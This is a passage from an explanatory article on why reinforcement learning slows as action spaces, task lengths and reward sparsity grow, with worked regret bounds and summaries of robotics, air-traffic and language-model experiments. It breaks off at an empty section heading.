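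In the worst case, then, regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, and a better algorithm could improve only the constant. But this applies only when the number of episodes is very large, because the regret bound also contains a second term, H³S²A(log K)², which dominates at first. In the example with 9 actions and 94 states, the first term overtakes it only after about 3 × 10¹⁸ episodes, ignoring constants. At one second per episode, that is nearly 100 billion years. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but the result is about the limits of learning and has little bearing on how long any robot needs to practise.

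### Joints multiply

These formulas grow linearly with A or with its square root, but A itself can grow very fast. A robot moves all its joints at once, so each action combines one setting for every joint. With five torque settings per joint, a robot with two joints has 5² = 25 possible actions, and one with six joints has 5⁶ = 15,625.

The table is for a robot that has to make a single choice. It uses the figure of 100 tries per action, for a gap of 0.1, and an assumed one second per try.

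| Joints | Joint actions | Tries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 125 | 12,500 | 3.5 hours |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1.6 million | 18 days |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ | 300 million years |

Finer control makes the number of actions grow faster with each added joint. With ten settings per joint, the six-joint arm has a million possible actions instead of 15,625. The table covers only one state, but a real arm needs a good action for every position it might be in.

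The last row can't be a realistic estimate, because the simulated 20-joint hand easily learned to position its fingertips. The calculation treats every combination of settings as a separate slot machine, as if a tiny change to one finger's torque could lead to a completely different result.

### Actions on a continuous scale

The torque on most robot joints can take any value between −1 and 1, so the number of actions, A, is infinite, and so is A/g². Learning is then possible only if the learner can assume something about how actions are related.

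The usual minimal assumption, called smoothness, is that similar actions have similar expected rewards. Suppose each of d joints has a setting between 0 and 1, and changing an action by some distance changes its expected reward by at most that distance. The learner can then lay a grid over the action space and treat the grid points as the arms of an ordinary bandit.

The spacing of the grid, r, involves a compromise. A coarse grid may miss the best action by up to about r, which costs up to r per round. A fine grid has about (1/r)^d points, and learning which of them is best costs an average of √(A/K), or √(r^(−d)/K), per round. The best compromise makes these two losses equal:

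r = √(r^(−d)/K), so r = K^(−1/(d+2))

The average regret therefore shrinks as K^(−1/(d+2)). *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) proves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a general class of action spaces in which d does not have to be a whole number.

Bringing the average regret down to 0.1 takes about 10^(d+2) rounds for d joints, ignoring constants. That is 1,000 rounds for one joint, 10,000 for two and 100 million for six. The bandit formula gives the same figure for six joints, because a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about ten points along each of six axes, or a million in all, and each needs about 100 tries. At one second per round, one joint would take 17 minutes and six would take more than three years.

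Improving precision also takes more rounds as joints are added. Halving the average regret takes 8 times as many rounds with one joint and 256 times as many with six.

According to *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008), every algorithm faces this dependence on dimension in the worst case, so a cleverer grid doesn't solve the problem in general. A smooth function can be nearly flat except for a small bump, and the learner has to search the whole space to find it. But *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* notes that other researchers had reduced regret to about √K by making an additional assumption about the function's shape near its peak.

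### What the bounds imply about a particular task

Each lower bound means that for every algorithm, there is some task on which it does at least this badly. The bounds don't show that every task with A actions is this hard to learn. Slivkins calls the √(AK) bound "worst-case" and points out that regret may be low on many or even most other tasks.

Slivkins's proof shows that a designer cannot avoid the bound for the bandit by switching algorithms. If the better action is chosen at random from A otherwise identical ones, every algorithm has an average regret at least on the order of √(AK). The bound therefore applies in full to any task that hides one slightly better action among many unrelated ones.

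*T-Learning* (Graziano, Gomez and colleagues, 2011) tested a toy task of roughly this kind. An agent chooses between a safe path with a reward of 1 and a balance beam with a reward of 2. At each of six points along the beam, one action always works, and each of the others has a 50% chance of making the agent fall. An agent that picks actions at random gets across only about once in 64 attempts, so the safe path looks better until the agent has found the reliable action.

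Graziano and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and found that the time to convergence rose linearly with the number of actions. With 101 actions and only 16 states, Q-learning took 675,341 steps on average. Their own method, which first learns which moves between states are worth making, took 23,511 steps, but its convergence time also rose linearly. The experiment shows that linear growth can occur in practice as well as in proofs. It is weak evidence about how common such growth is, because they designed the task to illustrate the problem their method addresses.

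Many tasks are easier than this because most actions are clearly bad. Slivkins gives a second regret bound for successive elimination, proportional to log K times the sum of 1/gap over all the inferior actions. Clearly inferior actions add little to this sum. If 9,999 out of 10,000 actions fall short by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the learner needs about 4 tries to reject each one instead of 100, and the total drops from a million to 40,000. Steier (2025) makes a similar point about tasks with many steps in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. When the best policy is well separated from the alternatives, the amount of experience needed can be far smaller than H³SA/ε². That amount is still a sum over actions, so it grows with the number of bad actions.

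A task can also have many good actions. Suppose that 2% of them are good enough. A random sample of 150 actions then has a 95% chance of containing at least one good one, and the learner can ignore the rest. The learner needs the same 150 samples whether the full action space has ten thousand actions or ten trillion. Pushing a door open is probably like this, since many combinations of joint torques would work, but typing a password isn't, because only one sequence of characters is correct.

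A small action space doesn't ensure fast learning either, because the formula also includes S and H. In the nine-action variant of the two-joint arm, ten numbers describe the state, and rounding each to one of ten values gives up to ten billion states. H³SA is then about 10¹⁶, so the general guarantee for finding a good policy would require roughly that many episodes. The guarantee is useless here because it has to cover tasks in which the states are all unrelated, while the positions of an arm are closely related.

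The arm that Lewis and colleagues trained shows that a real task can be far from the worst case. With six joints and targets in the far box, it usually learned the task within 1,000 episodes, or at most 100,000 actions. If each joint had five settings, there would be 15,625 possible combinations, and 100,000 actions would allow only about six tries of each, even before accounting for different targets and arm positions. That is far too few to compare the combinations if they are unrelated, so the arm must have applied what it learned from some actions to others it had never tried.

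## How structure and prior knowledge shrink a large action space

An agent controlling a robot arm can apply what it learns from one action to similar actions, because similar torques usually move the arm in similar ways. When actions are related like this, the number of actions is a poor guide to how much the agent has to learn.

Suppose a robot has six joints with five settings each and must choose once among the 15,625 combinations. If each joint contributes to the expected reward in proportion to its setting, the expected reward is a constant plus six weighted settings, so seven numbers determine the value of every combination. Every try provides evidence about all seven. Once the robot has estimated them, it can predict the reward for combinations it has never tried.

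The search for the best action also gets shorter. Each joint should be at its highest setting if its weight is positive and at its lowest if its weight is negative, so apart from ties, only 2⁶ = 64 combinations can be best. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) generalizes this argument by showing that if values are linear, an agent loses nothing by keeping only the corners of the action space. There can still be many corners, such as about a million for twenty joints.

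### Counting features instead of actions

The same idea extends to tasks with many steps. The designer describes each pair of a state and an action by a list of d numbers, called features, such as joint angles, torques and products of the two. A linear MDP is a task in which

expected reward = w · φ(s, a)

probability of moving to state s′ = μ(s′) · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is the list of features for state s and action a, while w and μ(s′) are lists of d unknown weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

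These conditions make the long-term value of an action linear too. That value is the immediate reward plus the value of each possible next state times its probability. Both parts are weighted sums of the same features, so

Q\*(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where θ = w + Σ μ(s′)V\*(s′), summed over next states s′

Q\* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally, and V\* is the best expected return from the next state. At each step of the episode, the agent has to estimate the d entries of θ instead of SA values. A lookup table is the special case with one feature for every state-action pair, so d = SA and the agent learns nothing about one pair from evidence about another.

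Optimistic least-squares value iteration exploits this structure. After each episode, it works backwards from the last step, finding the weights that best fit the observed rewards plus the estimated values of the next states. Like UCBVI, it adds an exploration bonus, here for unfamiliar combinations of features. Steier, citing a paper by Jin, Yang and Wang, gives its sample complexity as about d³H⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The power of H is higher than in the unstructured bound because states that share features also share estimation errors.

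The table compares the two formulas, ignoring constants and logarithms, for 50 steps per episode, a shortfall of at most 1 and an assumed ten features.

| Task | H³SA | d³H⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 94 states, 9 actions | 110 million | 6.3 billion |
| 10 billion states, 9 actions | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 billion |

The linear formula gives the lower figure only when SA exceeds d³H, which is 50,000 here, so a lookup table has the better guarantee for the small task. Even for the large task, 6.3 billion one-second episodes would take about 200 years. Like the unstructured bounds, the linear formula is too pessimistic to predict training times, but it explains why a huge number of states and actions doesn't necessarily make learning hopeless.

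### When the features are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the learner knows in advance a set of features that make both the rewards and the changes of state exactly linear. Suppose instead that a joint has settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with expected rewards of 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0. The best-fitting straight line is flat at 0.5, so the learner would rate every setting equally good, however much data it had. Adding the square of the setting as a feature fixes this, because the expected reward is exactly 1 minus that square.

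Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to an arbitrary neural network's features can create false confidence. He suggests testing the features by fitting a linear value estimate to data from a random policy and checking it on fresh data. The estimated value of each action should match the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the mismatch grows with episode length, the features are inadequate.

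Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, analyze tasks with safety constraints using separate terms for the error from limited data and the error from what the policy's features cannot represent. More data reduces only the first. They also note that the features need to capture only the differences between actions, because adding the same amount to every action's score in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

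Researchers have also looked for guarantees that don't require linearity. The learner might consider a large family of value functions, such as all those a certain neural network can represent. It can test each candidate by checking whether the value of an action matches the reward plus the value of the next state, and the mismatch is called the Bellman error. A candidate may have almost no error on all the data so far and still be badly wrong in situations a new policy reaches.

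The Bellman-Eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of policies in which a candidate can fit the data from all the earlier policies and still fail on the next. If every state and action is unrelated to the others, each can expose a new error. With d linear features, there are roughly d such failures, because the data soon fix the weights in every direction. According to Steier, a small Bellman-Eluder dimension is the broadest known condition sufficient for efficient learning with rich families of functions. However, broader conditions come with looser guarantees. The dimension is also hard to calculate for a particular neural network and task, so it is more useful for explaining why learning is possible than for planning a training run.

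### Choosing a few representative actions

A designer can also shorten the list of actions before learning starts. Zhou and Mannor compare this to stocking a pharmacy. A pharmacist needs both a painkiller and an antibiotic but doesn't need every drug, because similar drugs have similar effects.

Their method samples several versions of a task, solves each one with the full set of actions, and keeps the best action in each state. If the best action belongs to a given group of similar actions with probability p, then m samples all miss that group with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 0.1, 20 samples miss the group 12% of the time and 50 samples miss it only 0.5% of the time. When p is 0.01, 20 samples miss it 82% of the time, but the group contains the best action in only 1% of tasks. The method can therefore use far fewer actions than a grid, which must also cover regions that rarely contain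 the best action.

Zhou and Mannor tested this on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent could choose among 501 forces, and gravity and the pole's mass and length varied from one version to the next. They used 3 to 20 sampled versions to build small sets of forces, with at most 20 forces per state, and then trained agents on new versions. In 30 repetitions, agents with the small sets earned almost the same reward as agents with all 501 forces. They also trained faster, and their results varied less.

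The training times exclude the time spent building the set, which required solving each sampled version with all 501 forces. If a small set halved the training time, for example, a set built from 20 versions would save time overall only after 40 further versions. The method therefore suits large families of similar tasks but is of little use for a single new one.

### Building large commands from small ones

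Another approach is to give the agent a few small actions and combine them afterwards. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried this with two simulated aircraft in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. A human controller has well over 100 possible commands per aircraft. Their agent had five actions: do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. A comparison agent had 37, because it could turn either aircraft by up to 90 degrees in steps of 10.

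After each command, the agent received a penalty that faded to zero over ten steps, or one minute. A new command restarted the penalty, so several commands in a row drew a smaller total penalty than the same commands spread out, and the agent learned to give its commands in bursts. After training, a separate program merged each burst into one command. It froze the simulation and queried the policy repeatedly, updating the intended heading each time, until the policy stopped turning that aircraft. For instance, seven 10-degree turns became one 70-degree turn.

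Without the penalty, the agent gave an average of 113 commands per episode. The penalty cut this to 14.5, and merging cut it to 7.2. The agent with 37 actions gave 6.3. Carvell and colleagues report that the difference between 7.2 and 6.3 is not statistically significant, but a calculation from their standard deviations shows that it only just misses the usual 5% threshold, so the larger action space may have had a slight advantage. Both agents reached about the same reward in 2 million steps, but the one with five actions reached it sooner.

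The small action space had a clearer advantage when the agents also had to keep the aircraft apart. After more than 30 million training steps, or about 60 hours, the aircraft came within 5 nautical miles of each other in 1 of 100 episodes with the small action space and in 9 of 100 with the large one. The agents gave 81 commands per episode with the small action space and 126 with the large one, so on average both missed the target of fewer than 30 per aircraft. Carvell and colleagues compared only one trained policy of each kind, so luck in training may account for part of the difference.

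### Choosing what to control

An action can also control something more convenient than a motor. Bellegarda and Byl, in *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Robosimian, a robot with four limbs and 28 motors, to skate on wheels attached to its limbs. In one version, the policy could move each motor slightly forwards, slightly backwards or not at all, which gives 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations per step. In another, the policy moved the ends of the limbs, and a program calculated the joint angles needed. Each limb end could only shift sideways or turn, which left eight quantities to control and 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

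Over a million training steps, the policy that controlled the limb ends earned far more reward than the one that controlled the joints. The joint policy did worse even after 10 million steps, which took about 12 hours on a laptop, and it still often ended episodes early by hitting the ground or the robot's own body.

The experiment does not show how much of this difference came from the number of actions. The limb-end policy also received a shorter description of the state, and it could move each limb end only 10 centimetres either way from a suitable starting pose. The number of joints barely affected final success for Lewis and colleagues' arm, so these other advantages may have mattered more than the number of actions.

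An agent's performance can depend on what each action controls, even when the number of joints stays the same. Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to choose a torque, a speed or a position for each joint. Torques worked worst on the two-joint *Reacher* task but did better than the alternative on a walking task, and no option was best on every task.

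Schneider and colleagues also examined how small changes to the policy's network affected the training objective. For *Reacher*, the objective's surface was rugged under torque control, so a learner could easily get stuck. This might explain torque control's poor results, but on the walking task the surfaces looked alike even though performance differed. They used the same default training settings throughout, and better settings for each option might change the ranking.

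### Learning longer actions first

Longer actions reduce the number of decisions as well as the number of options. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model might learn such actions from examples before reinforcement learning starts. It divides the eventual loss of reward into what the agent loses because good actions are missing from its set and what it loses by using the remaining actions badly.

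For the loss from missing actions, they prove that the number of expert demonstrations needed is on the order of

M × log(A/δ)/σ

where M is the size of the smallest set of actions that is good enough for every task, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and σ is roughly the share of tasks for which the chosen set may be inadequate. With M = 100, A = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 13,800 demonstrations, ignoring constants. Multiplying A by 100 raises the figure only to 18,400, but doubling M doubles it. The number of useful actions therefore matters much more than the total. The result assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal expert, which is not true of most human work.

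Their convergence theorem covers the loss from using actions badly. It concerns policy iteration, a method that calculates the value of every action under the current policy, switches to better actions and repeats. If a reward one step later counts γ times as much as an immediate one, and every action lasts τ steps, the method finds the best policy within a number of rounds on the order of

S(A − 1)/(1 − γ^τ)

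With γ at 0.99, extending actions from one step to ten makes this about ten times smaller. Cutting the number of actions from 1,000 to 10 makes it another 111 times smaller.

The theorem has limited bearing on learning by trial and error, because policy iteration uses exact values and its rounds are not episodes. A language model's state is also all the text so far, so S is enormous. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead used GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones.

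In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues treated each line of Python code as a basic action and added comments as longer actions, since a comment can state the purpose of several lines. They rewarded the model for comments that made the next human-written lines easier to predict, and subtracted a small penalty for each comment. They then trained it on the code with these comments included. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four coding tests, before any reinforcement learning on the problems themselves.

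| Model | Original | Trained on code alone | Trained on code with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |

Training with comments beat training on code alone by more than 4 points for the two small models but only 1.2 for the largest. When Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, the models trained with comments improved faster and reached higher final scores. The team ran this comparison only two or three times per model.

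When the penalty was too small, the model wrote a comment before nearly every line, which saved no decisions, and when it was too large, the model wrote none. A smaller action space may not explain the gains, because the model could still write any line of code. Comments may also help by letting the model plan before it writes the code.

### How language models manage so many actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token is an action, and the model typically chooses among tens of thousands at every step. With 50,000 to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token sequences. An agent that chose at random would almost never write a sensible sentence, let alone a correct answer.

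Pretraining makes learning feasible by putting most of the probability on a few sensible continuations. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread and gives an effective number of choices. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, where p is each token's probability. The table uses invented probabilities for the next token after "She put the dirty plate in the".

| Next token | Probability | −p × log p |
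|---|---|---|
| sink | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.361 |
| kitchen | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| bin | 0.04 | 0.129 |
| 49,996 others, equally likely | 0.01 in total | 0.154 |

The entropy is 1.28, and e^1.28 is about 3.6. The model's choice is therefore about as uncertain as a choice among 3.6 equally likely tokens, although 50,000 are available.

If every step had the same entropy, there would be about 100 billion effective sequences of 20 tokens. That is still too many to try, but the model does not need to, because many of them may be acceptable. If one in 100 of its answers is correct, it will need 100 attempts on average to produce a correct one. Reinforcement learning can then make similar answers more likely.

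A model with low entropy can still be a poor starting point, because it may be confidently wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that neither the entropy nor the performance of the starting policy guarantees better results after reinforcement learning.

### What a smaller action space can lose

Removing actions speeds up learning, which helps in a short training run, but it may remove the best action, which can hurt in a long one. Suppose a designer cuts 10,000 unrelated actions to 10, and the best remaining action is worse than the best original one by 0.05 per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over K rounds is about √(10,000K) with the full set and √(10K) + 0.05K with the small set. After a million rounds, the small set has the lower regret, about 53,000 compared with 100,000. But the small set keeps losing 0.05 per round, and after about 3.7 million rounds the full set has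 the lower regret.

The loss can be much larger on unusual tasks. Zhou and Mannor give an example with two kinds of task, in which the best action for one is always the wrong action for the other. If 90% of tasks are the common kind, a designer who samples five tasks has a 59% chance of seeing only that kind, and will then keep only the actions that suit it. When the rare kind appears, the agent's return can fall from 6 to 1.3.

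Robosimian had a restriction of this sort. On uneven ground, the policy that controlled its limb ends reached a target in 57 of 100 attempts, compared with 23 for a hand-designed sequence of movements. But when the robot drifted too far sideways, it got stuck because the range of its limbs was too narrow for it to get back. Bellegarda and Byl suggest that wider ranges might make the policy more robust.

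Pretraining rarely removes an action, but it can make the action so unlikely that the model almost never tries it. In the example of the dirty plate, each of the 49,996 other tokens has a probability of about 1 in 5 million, which is 100 times lower than the 1 in 50,000 it would have if the model chose tokens at random. If the best answer depends on two such tokens in a row, each with that probability, the model will produce the pair about once in 25 trillion attempts. Until it does, reinforcement learning can't make that answer more likely, because there is no reward to learn from.

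## Why long and compound goals give rare and thin feedback

A language model almost never produces two unlikely tokens in a row, because their small probabilities multiply. For the same reason, success is rare for any goal that requires many things to go right. Rare success also reduces what the agent can learn from each attempt, since another failure adds little information. Both problems remain even when the reward captures the goal perfectly, so they are separate from the difficulty of specifying the reward.

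### How success becomes rare

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. If a single mistake ruins the attempt, the probability of success is

q × q × … × q = qⁿ

and the agent needs 1/qⁿ attempts on average to succeed for the first time. With 20 steps and even odds at each, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 attempts. At one minute per attempt, they would take two years, and the agent would still have a 37% chance of not having succeeded once.

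The table gives the average number of attempts before the first success.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 1 million | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 2.9 | 8.2 | 194 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Small improvements in each step therefore make a large difference on long tasks. To succeed at least half the time, an agent must keep its error rate per step to 3.4% or less over 20 steps, and to 0.7% or less over 100. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the maximum error rate.

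The formula also applies to compound goals, which require several conditions to hold at once. A robot that meets each of five independent conditions 80% of the time meets all five only 33% of the time.

Real tasks are often easier, because the agent can correct many mistakes, as when a robot drops a screw and picks it up again. If the agent notices each failed step and repeats it, a step with success probability q takes 1/q tries on average, and a task with n such steps takes n/q. For 20 steps with a 50% chance of success each, that is 40 tries at single steps, instead of about a million attempts at the whole task. This doesn't help when a mistake is permanent, as it may be when a robot drops a plate.

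Successes and failures also tend to cluster. The household robot system that met 64% of its conditions on average in the BEHAVIOR simulator completed 45% of its attempts in full. If the conditions were independent and each held 64% of the time, a chore with two conditions would succeed 41% of the time and one with five only 11%. The comparison is rough because chores differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the robot tended either to meet all of a chore's conditions or to miss many of them. The formula qⁿ therefore applies best to tasks with many separate, irreversible steps.

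### Blind and directed exploration

A combination lock has this structure. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses a mathematical version of the lock, which goes back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons, to show how badly a standard learning method can fail.

In the lock with 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the agent starts in a special state. At each of the first ten steps, one action keeps it there, and the other three send it to a random other state, and it can't get back until the next episode. During the last ten steps the agent stays where it is, and it can earn a reward only in the special state.

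An agent that acts at random gets through the first half with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. Q-learning does no better if it explores by occasionally picking a random action (ε-greedy exploration). All its value estimates stay at zero until the first reward, so they do not favor any action. In general, the number of episodes it needs grows as A^(H/2), exponentially in the length of the task.

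According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), ε-greedy is a reasonable method for a bandit, though its regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. On the lock, its regret is exponential in H, because an agent that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess every action correctly in the same episode.

An agent that explores deliberately can find the right actions one at a time. Suppose it knows that leaving the special state is a mistake. It tries an action at the first step and, if that fails, tries another in the next episode. Once it finds the right one, it repeats it and starts testing actions at the second step. Each step takes at most three failed episodes and 1.5 on average, so the agent gets through the first half after 16 episodes on average and 31 at most.

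A learner normally doesn't know which states are dead ends, so it has to explore those too. Optimistic methods such as UCBVI do this by adding a bonus for seldom-tried actions, which leads the agent back to states it has explored little. Their regret on such tasks grows polynomially with the number of states S, the number of actions A and the episode length H. Exponential learning times therefore come from blind exploration and aren't inevitable in long tasks.

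Directed exploration requires the agent to recognise the state it is in and return to it later. A real padlock gives no sign that the first three dials are right, so an agent can tell its situations apart only by the actions it has taken. Each history of actions then counts as a separate state, and with 4 actions and up to 10 steps there are about 1.4 million of them. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it doesn't help that the exploration needed is only polynomial in the number of states. Returning to an earlier state is also harder outside a simulator, where somebody may have to restore the half-finished task by hand.

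Language models face a similar problem because they rarely produce the same long text twice, so they seldom return to the same state. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any method of training a pretrained model further may, in the worst case, need a number of rewards that grows exponentially with the length of the response to improve the model significantly. Training can avoid this exponential growth if it can check after every token whether the response is still correct, as if a combination lock clicked after each correct digit.

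### Longer goals in a small grid

In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021) tested how the length of a goal affects learning in a setting simple enough to check by hand. An agent moved between the squares of a grid and received a reward of 1,000 for visiting certain squares in a given order. One goal was to visit two neighbouring squares, another was to visit a corner, the centre and a second corner, and the third was to reach the far corner and return to the starting point.

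They enlarged the grid from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, which lengthened the routes. In each of 50 runs, the agent had 1,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, and it took a random action 10% of the time. It learned by averaging the total reward that followed each action.

For the two longer goals, the agent's chance of coming within 10% of the best possible result fell steeply between the 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids and was zero on the 7 × 7 grid. On a 5 × 5 grid, the average return for the corner-centre-corner goal stayed just below zero, so the agent hardly ever received the reward. When Lenaers and van Otterlo added partial credit, results declined much less with grid size.

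The shortest route for that goal on the 5 × 5 grid takes 16 steps. An agent that knew the route but strayed at 10% of the steps would follow it without error only 19% of the time. An agent choosing among four directions at random would follow one particular 16-step route about once in 4 billion attempts. Its actual chance of success is far higher, because many routes work and it has 50 steps to correct detours, but it was still too low for 1,000 episodes to be enough.

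A larger grid has more states as well as longer routes, so these results don't fully separate the two effects. Two other experiments suggest that the number of states alone is a poor guide to difficulty. When Lenaers and van Otterlo blocked one square of a 3 × 3 grid, the agent had fewer states to learn about but did worse. They suggest this was because the agent could now enter the goal from only one neighbouring square instead of two.

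In the other experiment, the agent's chance of moving on from one square fell from 80% to 10% if it arrived by the direct route. Keeping track of how it had arrived added only one state to the task but made learning much harder. Both results come from a single learning method on tiny grids, but they fit the argument about locks, in which learning time depends on how few action sequences succeed.

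### How much one reward can reveal

Rare success also limits how much the agent can learn from each attempt. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure only 0.0014. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the average information in a pass-or-fail reward:

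bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The last column of the table applies to methods such as GRPO. If all eight answers to a problem fail, none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from them.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Chance that 8 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 57% |
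| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.000021 | 47,000 | 0.0008% |

Success is so rare on the lock with 4¹⁰ combinations that it yields only 0.000021 bits of information per attempt. Identifying the correct combination takes 20 bits, which at that rate requires nearly a million attempts, about the same as the direct calculation gave. If the lock clicked after each correct action, the first guess at each step would have a one-in-four chance of being right and would provide 0.81 bits.

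The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.081 bits per attempt. Attempts are most informative at a success rate of 50%, and they provide little information again when only the last few failures remain to be removed.

A demonstration, by contrast, provides more information when the model is less likely to succeed. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, seeing the answer provides 10 bits, almost 900 times as much as an average attempt of its own. At a success rate of 50%, the two provide the same amount. At 90%, an attempt provides 0.47 bits and a demonstration only 0.15. This is one reason to begin with examples and continue with trial and error, as the robots that started from human demonstrations did. The rule of thumb that an untrained robot needs ten chance hits in 20,000 steps also reflects how little a robot learns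 from trial and error when success is rare.

Low success rates also make training erratic. Suppose the learner updates its policy after every batch of 64 attempts and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. About 94% of batches contain no success. A batch with one success has a success rate of 1/64, about sixteen times the true rate. The policy therefore hardly changes for long periods and then shifts sharply because of a single attempt, which may have succeeded by luck.

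### One bit after thousands of tokens

The information in each reward also has to be compared with the length of the attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, does this for language models in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the actual one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a token can provide. Knowing how common each token is lowers the figure to about 11 bits. Once the model has learned to use context, it can predict most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that each then provides about 3 bits.

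In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes out its whole reasoning before it receives a reward. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. With more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and at most one bit per reward, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining.

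Longer tasks give less feedback per token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model would need about a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. A pass-or-fail reward would then provide less than one bit per million tokens, even at the ideal success rate of 50%. A model that practised on month-long projects would get one bit per project.

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less in either kind of training. A score for partial success could provide more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, because whether an answer was correct nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board seldom does.

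He nevertheless guesses that, at this low rate, reinforcement learning can produce great skill in the areas it covers but will improve other areas less than pretraining did, because pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. The argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A few thousand rewards can noticeably improve a language model, even though each provides so little information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Much of the text in a model's attempts is irrelevant to whether they succeed. For example, correct answers may differ in length or notation. Over many attempts these differences cancel out, while features that help the model succeed keep appearing alongside the reward. A model that learns from demonstrations has no reward to distinguish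 these features, so it has to treat every token as equally important.

Researchers tested how small a change to a language model could be and still improve it. They froze the model's 7.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and trained only 13 new ones, which controlled the strength of fixed changes to the existing parameters. The training set had 7,500 school mathematics problems, and the model wrote four answers to each problem on each of three passes through the set. It therefore received 90,000 rewards, or at most 90,000 bits of information. By Ord's estimate, ordinary text would provide as much information in about 30,000 tokens, the length of a very short novel.

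| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so 208 bits of information were enough to raise the score by 15 points. The model must already have been able to solve most of these problems, because 208 bits could hardly contain a method for solving them. It probably learned something closer to when and how to use methods it already had.

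Some of the gain may have been even more superficial. In a second set of tests, the same model started at 88.2% on the school problems and reached 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's scores for these tests from earlier research. The lower starting score of 76% may partly reflect how the questions were worded or what answer format was required. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Across six tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

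The result also depends on the model. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

This suggests that reinforcement learning works well when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does. It would not work for learning English from nothing, because that requires far more information than pass-or-fail rewards can supply. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a similar limit on a smaller scale, in models that learned tasks such as multiplication from a mixture of examples, some with the working and others with only the answer. Models that switched to reinforcement learning too early could not benefit from it, probably because they did not yet produce enough correct working for the reward to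 reinforce.

### More training or longer answers

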